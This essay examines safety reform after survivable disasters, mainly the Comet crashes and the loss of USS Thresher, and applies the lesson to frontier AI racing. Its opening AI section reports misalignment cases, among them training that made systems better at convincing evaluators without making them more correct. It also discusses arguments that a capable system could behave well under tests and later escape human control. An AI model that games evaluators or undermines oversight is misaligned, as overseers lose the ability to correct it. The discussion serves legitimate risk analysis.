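# Safety reform after survivable disasters in technology races, and what it implies for AI

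## Survivable disasters, technology races and the question for AI

In several technology races, the largest safety reforms came only after a disaster that killed people but left the program able to continue. In early 1954, two de Havilland Comets, the first model of jet airliner to carry passengers, broke up over the Mediterranean, killing 56 people in total. British regulators grounded the Comet and eventually rewrote their rules on fatigue testing, according to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA. In April 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a test dive with 129 men aboard. The US Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a program that certifies the parts that keep the sea out of a submarine or help it recover from flooding, according to *USS Thresher* (2023) by NAVSEA, the Navy's engineering command. In January 1967, a launch pad fire killed the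 three Apollo 1 astronauts. NASA, the US space agency, then changed the hatch, cabin materials and spacesuits, and gained two new safety bodies independent of the Apollo managers, according to its *55 Years Ago* (2022).

The pattern supports two different expectations about artificial intelligence. The hopeful one is that AI will follow the same course as other industries in a hurry, which neglect safety until something terrible happens and then learn quickly. The other is that the AI industry might not get the chance to learn. All three programs still had investigators, a budget and a next vehicle to improve after their disasters. Some researchers think the first serious failure of an advanced AI system might leave none of these.

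A survivable disaster is a failure that does grave harm but leaves the program, or at least its society, able to investigate, correct the mistake and continue. After an irrecoverable failure, nobody can correct the mistake.

### Why racing works against safety

A technology race is a competition between firms, laboratories or states that offers a large reward for being first, or for keeping level with a rival, and penalizes delay. Safety work usually takes time, so a competitor that does it risks falling behind, a risk that a lone developer would not face.

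Economists have modeled this trade, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes several of their results. Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 that a bigger prize for arriving first can lead a team to give up more caution for a better chance of winning. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the same risk of disaster. In their model, the firms can keep racing forever when the risk is low, but do not race at all when it is high. Restraint is harder to sustain if each firm can hide its progress.

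In a model like that, a disaster could matter by changing what the firms believe about the risk. If both had thought it was low, a fatal accident might move them into the cautious regime very quickly. This is an inference from the model, not one of its results, but it would explain why reform might come late and all at once.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the pull toward racing into three parts and estimates the size of each. The first is discounting, which makes future harm count for less than present gain. The second is the hazard externality, the harm from a developer's gamble that falls on others. The third is the contest for first place. A developer would discount future harm even without a rival, so calling off a race would not by itself make the developer careful.

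*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a two-player race and chose between safe and unsafe development. It tested whether players responded mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race, and found that falling behind drove the unsafe choices. A two-player game is weak evidence of how company boards make decisions, and the Comet does not fit the finding well, since de Havilland was ahead.

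### Before the disaster or after it

Reactive reform means safety rules, spending or redesign that people adopt because of a past failure. Anticipatory safety work means the same kinds of measures, adopted before the failure they are meant to prevent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar contrast in *Existential Risks* (2002), describing the reactive approach as "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience". He wrote that the proactive alternative requires foresight about new kinds of threat and a willingness to pay for prevention.

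Reacting to an accident has advantages, because engineers know what broke and the money goes to a hazard that certainly exists. Anticipatory work can address the wrong hazard, and a developer who refuses every untried design keeps the dangers of the old one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, calls governments' version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers can entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

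A near miss, an event that could have become a disaster but did little or no harm, offers a partial solution. US workplace-safety bodies define the term more strictly. The University of Utah's *A near miss* uses a definition from the federal regulator OSHA and the National Safety Council that excludes events causing any injury, illness or damage. A rule made after a near miss counts as both reactive and anticipatory, because it comes after the near miss but before the disaster. Unlike the reforms after the Comet, Thresher and Apollo 1 losses, such a rule does not depend on people having died.

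The university adds that most serious and catastrophic accidents followed earlier warnings or near misses. That may well be true, but it is less helpful than it sounds, because it leaves out the near misses that weren't followed by such an accident. An engineer looking at a near miss beforehand can't easily tell which kind it is.

### What a disaster can spare

A disaster can spare the people aboard, the program, or the society that could learn from it, and it can spare one while destroying another. Bostrom's grid similarly sorts risks by how many people they affect (one person, a group or all of humankind) and whether those people can recover. A risk is endurable if they can, and terminal if it annihilates or permanently cripples them. Genocide, for instance, is terminal for a people but endurable for the species. The grid has no row for programs, though they can also end permanently.

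The Mars Observer, an uncrewed NASA probe launched in September 1992 on an $813 million mission, is a simple example. Controllers lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapors had leaked into the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, points out that a manager or scientist who had staked a career on the project had only one try, while humanity had many. Engineers were still there after the loss to work out a probable cause and build other probes.

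The people aboard died in the Comet, Thresher and Apollo 1 disasters, but the program and the society survived in each case. Reform requires only that the society survive, with someone to investigate and someone to build the next machine. If the program ends, a competitor can still apply the lesson, though the people who knew the machine best may have scattered by then. Whether a program survives depends not only on the death toll but also on whether someone keeps funding it.

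### Why an AI failure might be different

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They fit the definition of racers well, and their leaders increasingly talk as if the pace were a problem. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs, after years of feuds and competition, endorsed slower development within nine hours on one Saturday in September. States are racing too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that fear of a rival's decisive lead could push otherwise responsible actors to cut corners, and that officials might come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

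In this literature, loss of control usually starts with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment does not require malice or even much intelligence. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which always lay in the same place during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often.

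In experiments like these, researchers can see the fault and retrain the system. The worry is that a system could prevent them from doing so. Bengio and colleagues reserve their gravest category for scenarios in which regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". For that to happen, a system would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gave it the access and opportunity. Only the scenarios in which regaining control is impossible are strictly irrecoverable, since a failure that took years and a fortune to undo would be dreadful but still survivable.

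Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who wrote the essay on the Mars Observer, thinks the impossible end is the likely one. He argues that any experiment people can be sure of surviving must involve a system too weak to defeat them, and that a system that reasons correctly will know this. Its good behavior then shows little about what it would do with real power, much as watching someone look after ten dollars shows little about whether to trust them with a billion. On this view, the first critical try, when people first depend on an AI system's good behavior to avoid an irrecoverable failure, would happen under conditions that no earlier test had reproduced.

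Others find the case unproven. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, argues that the danger depends on open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The last question bears most directly on the comparison with aircraft and submarines. There could be warning shots, limited AI failures that show a larger danger while people can still correct it. One reader who replied to Yudkowsky's essay wrote that both sides can accept that there is a first critical try, but they disagree about how much experience with weaker systems carries over to it.

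AI companies are preparing for a disaster that people survive. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what a public and political revolt might look like after a catastrophic AI event.

### Three claims inside one observation

The remark that safety follows disaster runs together three claims, any of which could fail in a given case:

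1. Serious safety spending waited for a disaster.
2. The disaster caused the reform that came after it.
3. The reform worked, and it lasted.

To tell whether a program spent on safety only after a disaster, we have to know what it was doing beforehand, which is easy to overlook after a dramatic disaster. De Havilland tested the Comet's cabin to higher pressures than the rules required, as the FAA notes, and the results misled its engineers about how long the metal would last. The company was willing to spend on safety in advance, but it lacked knowledge that a bigger budget for the same tests would not have supplied.

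Cause is harder to establish, because we can't observe what the Navy would have done if the Thresher had not sunk in 1963. NAVSEA dates SUBSAFE to two months after the loss. This short gap suggests that the loss was decisive, but it could also mean that engineers had already worked out much of the program and their superiors finally approved it. Documents from before an accident, such as ignored warnings, refused budget requests and half-drafted standards, help to distinguish between these explanations.

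It is easy to overstate the success of a safety reform because disasters are rare. Suppose a fleet loses one vessel every ten years on average, and the losses are independent. Even without reform, the chance of a decade with no losses is about 37%. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a reform worked until it has lasted much longer than the average interval between earlier accidents.

Even a reform that works may fade. NASA lost seven more astronauts when the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, and Scientific American's *50th Anniversary of Apollo 1 Fire* (2017) counts one more deadly accident. An agency can therefore overhaul itself after one disaster and still have another. The shuttle was a different vehicle, though, so these accidents do not show that the Apollo reforms failed.

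The answers matter for AI even if its first disaster is survivable. If some racers did serious safety work before a disaster, that would be some reason to think frontier AI developers can do the same. And if reforms tend to decay, a survivable AI disaster would improve safety less than the famous cases suggest.

Every disaster that anyone has studied left survivors to study it, so the historical record will show a society that recovered, however likely an irrecoverable disaster may be in the future. Bostrom concluded in 2002 that trial and error is unworkable for risks to humanity as a whole, because there is no opportunity to learn from the error. If the first serious failure of an advanced AI system is irrecoverable, reform afterward will be impossible, and only the safety work that developers and governments did beforehand will matter. How much they could do in time depends partly on whether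 smaller failures come first and resemble the large one closely enough to show how to prevent it.

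## The Comet crashes and the race to sell jet airliners

After the Second World War, American companies looked certain to dominate the market for passenger aircraft. The American Douglas DC-3 had carried 90 percent of the world's airline passengers in 1939, according to New Atlas' *The Comet, the 707, and the disaster that shaped the Jet Age*. Britain's best hope was the jet engine. De Havilland, which had built military aircraft during the war, decided to skip another generation of propeller airliners and build a jet.

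De Havilland's engineers began designing the Comet in September 1946. Four months later the state airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), and the Ministry of Supply signed a contract for Comets, two and a half years before a prototype flew. These dates come from the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), in which the judge Lord Cohen set out what went wrong. A Canadian rival, the Avro Jetliner, first flew two weeks after the Comet but never reached production. On May 2, 1952, a BOAC Comet left London for Johannesburg on the world's first scheduled jet passenger service. The Comet was about 100 mph faster than the quickest propeller airliner and carried more than 30,000 passengers in its first year. Boeing did not roll out its own jet airliner prototype until 1954.

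### A thin skin under high pressure

To make money, the Comet had to fly high and weigh little. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice the height of other airliners, where the air is too thin to breathe. The cabin therefore held air at 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi) above the outside pressure, a difference about 50 percent greater than usual. A heavier structure would have left less capacity for passengers and fuel, so de Havilland wanted a light skin that could hold this pressure.

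Each flight pressurized the cabin and then released the pressure. Metal that can carry a heavy steady load for years may break if a smaller load comes and goes thousands of times. In this process, called metal fatigue, a tiny crack forms and each cycle lengthens it until the remaining metal gives way. The higher the stress in each cycle, the fewer cycles the metal survives. Steel can bear a low enough repeated load forever, but aluminum alloys generally cannot, so an aluminum cabin will eventually wear out.

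Openings in a pressurized cabin's skin shorten its life. The tension in the skin has to pass around each window, so it builds up at the corners. This stress concentration is worse when the corners are tight, and a rivet or bolt hole nearby raises the stress further. A cabin that is more than strong enough on average can therefore start to crack at one small spot.

De Havilland's engineers knew about fatigue, but they believed that a strong enough cabin would not fail from it. British rules required a cabin to withstand a third more than its working pressure without permanent deformation. De Havilland tested to double the working pressure. The Air Registration Board (ARB), to which the government delegated much of the work of certifying aircraft, agreed that a cabin that passed this test would not fail from fatigue in service. During development, engineers pressurized a 26-foot front section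 of cabin about 30 times to pressures between the working pressure and double that, and 2,000 times to slightly above the working pressure.

By the middle of 1952, just after the Comet entered service, specialists were starting to doubt this reasoning. In October a committee on military aircraft drafted a rule requiring 10,000 repeated loadings, and in June 1953 the ARB proposed 15,000 for civil aircraft. The next month, 14 months after the first passenger flight, de Havilland resumed testing its old front section and pressurized it about 16,000 more times. The skin cracked at the corner of a window in September, after about 18,000 cycles in all. The margin looked ample, because the company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life and none had yet made many more than 800.

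The earlier overload had spoiled the test. At double pressure, the metal at the window corners stretched permanently, while the skin around it sprang back afterward. This squeezed the corners, so in later cycles the pressure had to overcome the squeeze before it could stretch them. The corners of the test section were therefore under much less stress than those of a new Comet, and lasted far longer.

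Engineers could miss this partly because De Havilland had calculated an average stress over two or three inches of skin. Its figure near the window corners was about 28,000 psi, less than half the 65,000 psi at which the alloy broke. Government engineers later estimated 43,000 psi at the very edge. De Havilland objected that its test section had survived doubled pressure, which by that estimate would have produced 86,000 psi and broken it. Cohen's technical advisers replied that the metal had stretched instead of breaking. This stretching had also lengthened the section's life in the fatigue test.

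Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, told the inquiry he had known the overload might lengthen the section's life, but had thought that so many cycles left an ample safety margin. Cohen found this reasonable given what engineers knew at the time. That seems a little generous, because the ARB's draft rule called for cycles well above the working pressure, to allow for how widely fatigue life varied between cabins built to the same drawings. De Havilland ran its cycles at about the working pressure, and because it tested only one section, it could not tell whether that section was typical.

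### The decision to fly again

A Comet broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta on May 2, 1953, a year to the day after the first service, killing all 43 people aboard. An Indian court blamed severe gusts or the pilot's handling of the aircraft. That is still the official cause, and Cohen found no sufficient reason to doubt it.

On January 10, 1954, the Comet that had opened the jet service left Rome for London in good weather and broke up at about 27,000 feet near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. BOAC suspended its Comet flights at once, although the government left the Comet's certificate of airworthiness in force. A newsreel that week, *Comets grounded for Examination* (1954), described mechanics stripping down each aircraft and testing its parts for signs of metal fatigue.

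A committee from BOAC, de Havilland and the ARB, led by the BOAC engineer Charles Abell, drew up a list of possible causes. It suspected fatigue from the start, but mainly in the wings, because gusts load the wings far more often than flights load the cabin, and because a prototype's wing had just cracked in testing. De Havilland's engineers thought the 18,000 cycles had settled any doubt about the cabin. The committee considered fire the most likely cause, and among the many modifications it made were steel plates around the engines in case a turbine blade broke, which had never happened. De Havilland's flawed test had reassured people before the crash, and afterwards it helped to steer the investigators away from the cause.

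BOAC decided to resume passenger flights, and the government approved. On February 19 the airline's chairman wrote to the minister of transport, Alan Lennox-Boyd, that if no new clue to the cause emerged, BOAC would have taken all possible steps once the modifications were complete. The minister asked the Air Safety Board, an advisory body, for its opinion. Both the board and the ARB recommended that the Comet return to service. Lennox-Boyd announced BOAC's decision on March 8, and he later reminded Parliament that it had his "full concurrence", according to Parliament's official record, Hansard (1954). Passenger flights resumed on March 23.

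Neither board claimed to know why the aircraft had crashed, but in effect the Comet could fly unless someone showed what was wrong with it. The Air Safety Board's chairman, Sir Frederick Bowhill, told the minister that nobody had found a satisfactory explanation and that the crashes near Elba and Calcutta might share an unknown cause. Even so, he wrote that engineers had done everything humanly possible and that he saw "no justification for imposing special restrictions".

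The two boards were also less independent than they might seem. Lord Brabazon chaired the ARB and sat on the Air Safety Board. Aircraft makers and airlines each held four of the ARB's 18 seats. ARB representatives had served on Abell's committee, and Arnold Hall, who would soon lead the investigation, belonged to the Air Safety Board when it gave its advice.

It is hard to say how far the race influenced the decision to resume flights. None of the letters that Cohen quoted mentions Boeing, national prestige or lost revenue, though officials might not have put such motives in writing. Cohen also heard that neither Britain nor other countries normally grounded every aircraft of a type after one unexplained crash, so BOAC had already been more cautious than was usual. He blamed nobody for resuming flights.

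The evidence is consistent with race pressure but doesn't prove it. The timing is more suspicious than the letters. The Royal Navy was still raising wreckage from the seabed when flights resumed. The engines had reached de Havilland only two days earlier, and the front of the cabin did not come up until April 3. An airline with less to lose from delay might have waited. But in March nobody expected the Navy to recover nearly as much as it did, so BOAC may have thought there was little to wait for.

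On April 8, sixteen days after flights resumed, a Comet on charter to South African Airways broke up near Naples, killing all 21 aboard. Like the Elba aircraft, it was near the top of its climb out of Rome. Its cabin had passed a test at a third above working pressure less than two months earlier, which shows that a single high-pressure test reveals little about fatigue. BOAC stopped Comet flights again that night, and by April 12 the government had withdrawn the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

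### The tank and the seabed

The investigation went to the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, the government aviation laboratory that Hall directed. The modifications seemed to have ruled out many other explanations, and two similar crashes made cabin failure harder to dismiss. On April 18 Hall decided to put a complete Comet cabin through repeated pressure cycles.

Engineers built a steel tank 112 feet long around a Comet that BOAC had flown, with its wings sticking out through rubber seals, according to Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*. They filled both the tank and the cabin with water, then pumped more into the cabin to raise the pressure. Air would have burst the cabin with the force of a 500-pound bomb and probably destroyed the evidence. Water barely compresses, so a cabin full of it splits fairly gently. Jacks moved the wings up and down to imitate gusts, and five minutes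 in the tank simulated a three-hour flight.

The aircraft had made 1,230 pressurized flights before it went into the tank. After another 1,830 cycles, or 3,060 in all, the cabin split from the corner of an escape-hatch window, where the metal showed signs of fatigue. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* dates the failure to June 24, just under ten weeks after Hall ordered the test. BOAC had kept its Comets out of passenger service for just over ten weeks after Elba, so a lack of time was not the main obstacle to finding the fault. The same test, ordered in January, might have exposed it before flights resumed. But nobody seriously suspected the cabin then, and Farnborough got far more resources only after the second crash.

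The tank test showed that a Comet could fail this way, but Hall's team needed the wreckage to show that the Elba aircraft had. The Navy searched the seabed with television cameras, the first time anyone had used them for such a job. At Farnborough, engineers broke up wooden models in midair and photographed how the pieces fell. After reviewing all the evidence, they asked for a wider search, back along the flight path toward Rome. In August they received a piece of cabin roof that an Italian fishing boat had trawled up.

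The piece contained two windows for a direction-finding aerial, and the metal around a bolt hole near a corner of the rear window showed fatigue. Paint marks and scratches showed that fragments of the cabin had hit the wings while the wings were still whole, so the cabin must have burst first. By the end of August the searchers had recovered about 70 percent of the aircraft's structure. The Naples wreck lay more than 3,000 feet down, too deep to recover, and Cohen said only that its cause was possibly the same.

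The figures in the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report show how different the test section was from the Comets that flew:

| Cabin | Highest known test pressure | Cycles before failure | Where the failure began |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | 16.5 psi | About 18,000 | Corner of a window |
| Comet in the Farnborough tank | 11 psi | 3,060 | Corner of an escape-hatch window |
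| Elba Comet | 11 psi | 1,290 | Probably a bolt hole near the corner of an aerial window |
| Naples Comet | 11 psi | 900 | Unknown |

Walter Tye, the ARB's chief technical officer, was not fully convinced. He thought it improbable that two aircraft had both failed so much earlier than the one in the tank. Percy Walker, Farnborough's head of structures, replied that the fatigue lives of nominally identical structures under high stress could differ by a factor of at least nine. The lives of the three Comets differed by a factor of only a little more than three. Under questioning, he said he expected the cabins' total life to be "very short indeed", according to a news agency report, *Comet Inquiry*. Tye couldn't suggest another cause, and Cohen accepted fatigue as the explanation for the Elba crash.

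The story that square passenger windows brought down the Comets is therefore wrong in its details. The Elba failure started at an aerial opening in the roof, and nobody knows where the Naples failure started. But New Atlas goes too far in calling the window explanation a myth. The aerial openings were squarish windows too, and de Havilland's test section had cracked at a cabin window. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) reported further tests on a Comet cabin and dealt mainly with cracks at window corners. Cohen concluded that the stress was too high around all the openings, so rounding the passenger windows alone would not have been enough.

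### What changed

De Havilland promised to use thicker metal in the cabin and to redesign and strengthen the windows and other openings. These changes gave up some of the lightness that had made the first Comet attractive, but let the cabin tolerate small flaws. The company also said it would approve a crack repair only if the repaired part would be as strong and last as long as an undamaged one.

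The ARB decided that makers of new pressurized aircraft would need to supply at least two airframes of each prototype, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. The Press reported that one witness had advised sacrificing a complete aircraft of every new design to find its safe life. According to the FAA, a revised British rule in July 1956 required fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests. The rule ruled out de Havilland's mistake of using the same cabin for both.

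Cohen left other parts of the system alone. Aircraft makers employed their own inspectors, whom the ARB supervised, and some people at the inquiry wanted those inspectors to answer to the ARB instead. Cohen refused to recommend this because he thought makers had to remain responsible for the quality of their own products, and that a second set of inspectors would add expense without necessarily adding safety.

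The Comet is a weaker example of reform prompted by disaster than its reputation suggests. De Havilland had spent heavily on tests before anyone died, and regulators had drafted fatigue rules before the Elba crash. Britain would probably have required some kind of fatigue test without the crashes. Regulators learned from them what a valid test looked like, and it became much harder to argue over the cost of a spare airframe.

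Fatigue failures continued after tests improved. In 1988 an 18-foot section of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, because fatigue and failing bonds in its skin had gone undetected. The FAA lists that accident among the later failures related to the Comet's. A new rule about prototypes could not by itself ensure that airlines found cracks in aging aircraft.

### Who gained from the lesson

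The program survived because it still had customers, several of them public bodies. The first Comets could not return to airline service without extensive and costly changes. But in February 1955 the government told Parliament that it was ordering modified Comet 2s for the Royal Air Force and that BOAC was considering a larger order for the new models (Hansard, 1955). The redesigned Comet 4 entered service in October 1958, more than four years after airlines had last flown a Comet.

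Those years badly hurt de Havilland's sales. On October 13, 1955, Pan American ordered 20 Boeing 707s and 25 Douglas DC-8s, according to New Atlas. That was 45 aircraft for one airline, while de Havilland built only 77 Comet 4s in total, according to Aerossurance. Even BOAC bought 707s. New Atlas reports that Boeing had built more than a thousand civil 707s by 1978. That figure looks somewhat high, but the 707 clearly outsold the Comet 4 by about ten to one.

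The Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks* describes the two American jets as already dominant when the Comet 4 appeared. They led in orders, but the Comet 4 flew the first transatlantic jet passenger service on October 4, 1958, and the 707 followed 22 days later. De Havilland had rebuilt its aircraft and won that small race, but it had lost the larger one for sales. Some programs ended after their disasters, while the Comet shows that a program can recover technically without regaining its market.

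Boeing might have won the race even if the Comet had never crashed. The 707 was faster than the Comet, could fly about twice as far without stopping, and could carry up to 181 passengers, while the first Comet service carried 36. But the Comet entered passenger service more than six years before the 707, and without the long grounding, de Havilland could have used that time to sell a bigger model.

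De Havilland's American rivals could use the results of the Comet investigation without paying for the salvage or the tank, or losing years of their own. Farnborough presented its findings at public hearings, and de Havilland published what it had learned in its company magazine and held discussions with organizations in Britain and abroad. Boeing made safety part of its sales pitch. In a public demonstration, five large blades struck a pressurized 707 fuselage, which leaked air but did not burst.

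De Havilland had designed the Comet for "safe life", which means giving a part a fixed working life and repairing or replacing it before it fails. Boeing used "fail-safe" design for the 707, in which other parts of the structure can carry the load if one cracks, and features in the skin stop the crack from spreading. Boeing had probably chosen much of that approach before it could learn from Cohen's report on the Comet, because it rolled out its prototype in 1954, before the report came out. Still, the Comet crashes gave Boeing a proven hazard to design against and airlines a strong reason to ask about it.

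The new British rules could also have favored foreign makers. When a member of Parliament asked whether imported aircraft would have to pass the same tank tests, the minister called that a different question and did not answer it.

Passengers benefit from an arrangement like this whichever company built their aircraft. It is much less attractive to a company in a race, because the first to fail suffers the losses and its competitors share what it learns. A company that expected this might prefer to keep its failures private. De Havilland could not do that once the government ordered a public inquiry.

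## The loss of USS Thresher and the Navy's submarine safety program

Unlike de Havilland, which raced other companies for customers, the US Navy was racing the Soviet Union. From the late 1950s the Soviets built submarines faster and in several new classes. The US Navy did not expect to match their numbers, so it wanted boats good enough to hunt Soviet submarines. *Effects of the USS Thresher Disaster upon Submarine Safety and Deep-Submergence Capabilities* (Callaghan, 1987), a history thesis that draws on interviews with submarine officers, identifies the Thresher as the first of these boats. It joined the fleet in August 1961. The U.S. Navy's *USS Thresher (SSN 593)* describes it as the fastest, quietest and deepest-diving submarine that any fleet had received.

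The program was moving quickly. Martin, a Navy captain who helped search for the wreck, recalls five new designs and eleven shipyards building or repairing submarines while the Navy was also introducing new steel, new missions and nuclear power. Experienced officers were scarce. According to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute by James Bryant, a retired Navy captain, the Thresher's captain and his deputy had taken up their posts three months before its last voyage, and neither had operated a deep-diving submarine of this kind.

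### Nearly twice as deep

A submarine's test depth is the greatest depth at which the Navy lets it operate. Other American submarines designed after the Second World War had a test depth of 700 feet. The Navy kept the Thresher's test depth secret, but naval historians put it at 1,300 feet. The hull would collapse at about 1,950 feet, one and a half times that depth.

Going deeper made every leak more dangerous. At 1,300 feet the sea presses on a hull with about 600 psi, nearly twice the pressure at 700 feet, and water comes through the same hole about a third faster. Surfacing is also harder, because a submarine rises by blowing compressed air into its ballast tanks to force the water out, and at twice the pressure the same air displaces only half as much water. The Thresher's pumps were almost useless at test depth, which left the engines to drive the submarine upward at an angle.

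The Navy had chosen to rely on engine power to bring its submarines to the surface. Nuclear propulsion had proved dependable, so designers made the ballast tanks smaller to gain speed, quietness and better sonar. Crews often let their submarines run slightly heavier than the surrounding water because they expected to be able to drive up with the engines. Dean Axene, the Thresher's first captain, told Callaghan that he had never counted on the ballast tanks as a major means of recovery at depth. If the Thresher lost reactor power at 1,300 feet, it would therefore have had very little else to save it.

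Bryant and a team of volunteers who studied the loss think its underlying cause was a failure to appreciate the implications of the new depth. Bryant wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2023 that many of the Thresher's systems were stronger versions of those on older submarines, when they should have been new designs. The toilets, for example, still used sea pressure to flush.

### What the Navy knew beforehand

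Shipyards joined most of the Thresher's seawater pipes by silver brazing, which seals the gap between two pieces with a melted silver alloy. A good brazed joint is as strong as a weld, and cheaper and quicker to make. But six brazed joints had recently failed on submarines after passing pressure tests. In August 1961 the office of the Navy's top officer wrote to submarine commands that seawater pipe failures kept happening "with alarming regularity", and listed incidents on several boats, including the Thresher. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the nuclear propulsion program, replaced brazed joints in reactor plants with welds, but other officials controlled the rest of the submarine.

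In early 1962 engineers perfected an ultrasonic test that showed how much of a brazed joint had bonded. That summer the Thresher entered Portsmouth Naval Shipyard for what became nine months of repairs and modifications. Workers tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 existing joints and found 14 percent substandard. In 2003 Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, then responsible for SUBSAFE's technical rules, testified to Congress that if the rest were similar, more than 400 of the submarine's joints were substandard (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003).

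The yard had already seen a similar result on another submarine, USS Skipjack. Captain John Guerry, a Portsmouth officer, testified in the U.S. Navy's *Record of Proceedings of a Court of Inquiry* (1963) that workers had tested 284 of the Skipjack's joints ultrasonically and one in four failed. That rate somewhat overstates the problem, because 59 of those joints had already failed another inspection. Of 109 joints that workers picked at random, 18 failed, or about 17 percent, close to the Thresher's rate. When the court's president asked whether the Skipjack results had worried the yard's managers about the Thresher, Guerry said he didn't believe they had.

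The yard stopped testing the Thresher's old joints at the end of 1962. Axene told Callaghan that the people in charge had agreed to stop because they could not otherwise finish the submarine in a reasonable time. Senior officers also believed that a joint must be sound if it had survived more than 40 trips to test depth, a series of explosive shock tests and another pressure test in the yard. De Havilland's engineers had trusted the Comet's cabin for much the same reason. The officers' argument was weak because the six joints that failed on other submarines had passed pressure tests too.

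But a substandard joint was not necessarily about to break. The test's limit was 40 percent bonding, and nobody knew exactly how dangerous a joint below that limit was. Axene later complained that too many people had become "mesmerized" by the joints.

There were also warnings about problems other than brazing. In 1960 an inspector reported that Portsmouth had accepted poor X-rays of hull welds, and the staff told him that production schedules usually left no time to retake them. Before the Thresher's first sea trials in 1961, Rickover told several Navy offices that its ballast system was weak at great depth. In a drill shortly before the submarine's last voyage, the crew took 20 minutes to find and isolate a simulated leak.

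The evidence that a race compromised safety is much stronger here than in the Comet case, because Navy officials said so themselves. The Navy's Court of Inquiry tied the faults it found to the "accelerated pace of the submarine program". Rear Admiral Brockett headed the Bureau of Ships, which designed and built the Navy's ships. He told Congress that the Navy had moved too far and too fast on military capabilities while safety fell behind.

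Still, the Navy had begun safety work before the disaster. Brockett's deputy reminded Congress that a study of how greater depth would affect submarine design had begun in 1958, and that the Navy had already fitted remote controls for closing seawater valves. People had noticed the right hazard and had a way to check for it, but they stopped checking in order to return a submarine to sea.

### Two accounts of the sinking

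On the morning of April 10, 1963, the Thresher began a deep dive about 220 miles east of Cape Cod, with 112 Navy personnel and 17 civilians aboard. A rescue ship, USS Skylark, kept in contact from the surface. As the Thresher approached test depth, the Skylark received a broken message about minor difficulties and an attempt to blow the tanks. Another unclear message included the number 900, according to NAVSEA. The hull collapsed soon afterward, killing all 129 people aboard, and the wreckage sank to 8,400 feet.

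The Court of Inquiry thought the loss had probably happened in four steps:

1. Water burst into the engine room through a hole between two and five inches across, perhaps where a brazed joint had failed.
2. The spray short-circuited electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down automatically.
3. Under the procedure for a shutdown, the crew cut off steam to the engines, so the submarine lost propulsion.
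4. The crew tried to blow the ballast tanks, but ice blocked the air lines.

To check the last step, the court ordered a test on the Thresher's sister ship, USS Tinosa, which was still under construction. Compressed air cools as it expands, and moisture in it froze on small strainers in the pipes. The court reported that the ice blocked them in about 30 seconds. In another article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Bryant and colleagues noted that Zack Pate, the officer who supervised the test, recalled that the air stopped and started for six minutes and did only a tenth of the work it should have. The engineers who planned the test had not known that the strainers were there, and nobody had ever fully tested the Thresher's own system.

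Bryant sued for the court's records in 2019, and the Navy began releasing them in September 2020. He and his fellow researchers accept that the reactor shut down and the ballast system failed, but they doubt that major flooding came first. They think the reactor shut down because its coolant pumps stopped, when the submarine was already too heavy from some combination of small leaks, poor trim and the squeezing of the hull at depth. One estimate puts the excess at about 20,000 pounds, which the engines could have overcome but the ballast system could not.

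Part of their evidence is the absence of flooding sounds. Bruce Rule, a Navy acoustics analyst who testified to the court, says the recording he studied had none of the strong resonant sounds he would expect from major flooding. The Skylark's crew heard air blowing and the hull collapsing, but no flooding. Bryant also points to photographs of the wreck, most of which the Navy took after the court finished its work. They show a crushed engine room. He argues that if major flooding had filled the hull, the pressure inside would have matched the pressure outside and the hull would not have imploded.

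The photographs are weaker evidence than the silence on the recordings. By a rough calculation, a hole of the size the court proposed would have let in at most a few hundred tons of water in the seven minutes between the pumps stopping and the hull collapsing. The Thresher displaced 4,300 tons, so most of the hull would still have held air and could have imploded. But the acoustic evidence is incomplete. The chart that Rule showed the court is missing from the released records, and he says the Navy released a different chart in its place. Rickover's staff also disputed what the recordings showed about the pumps. Other experts who had agreed with Rule then changed their testimony, under pressure according to Rule.

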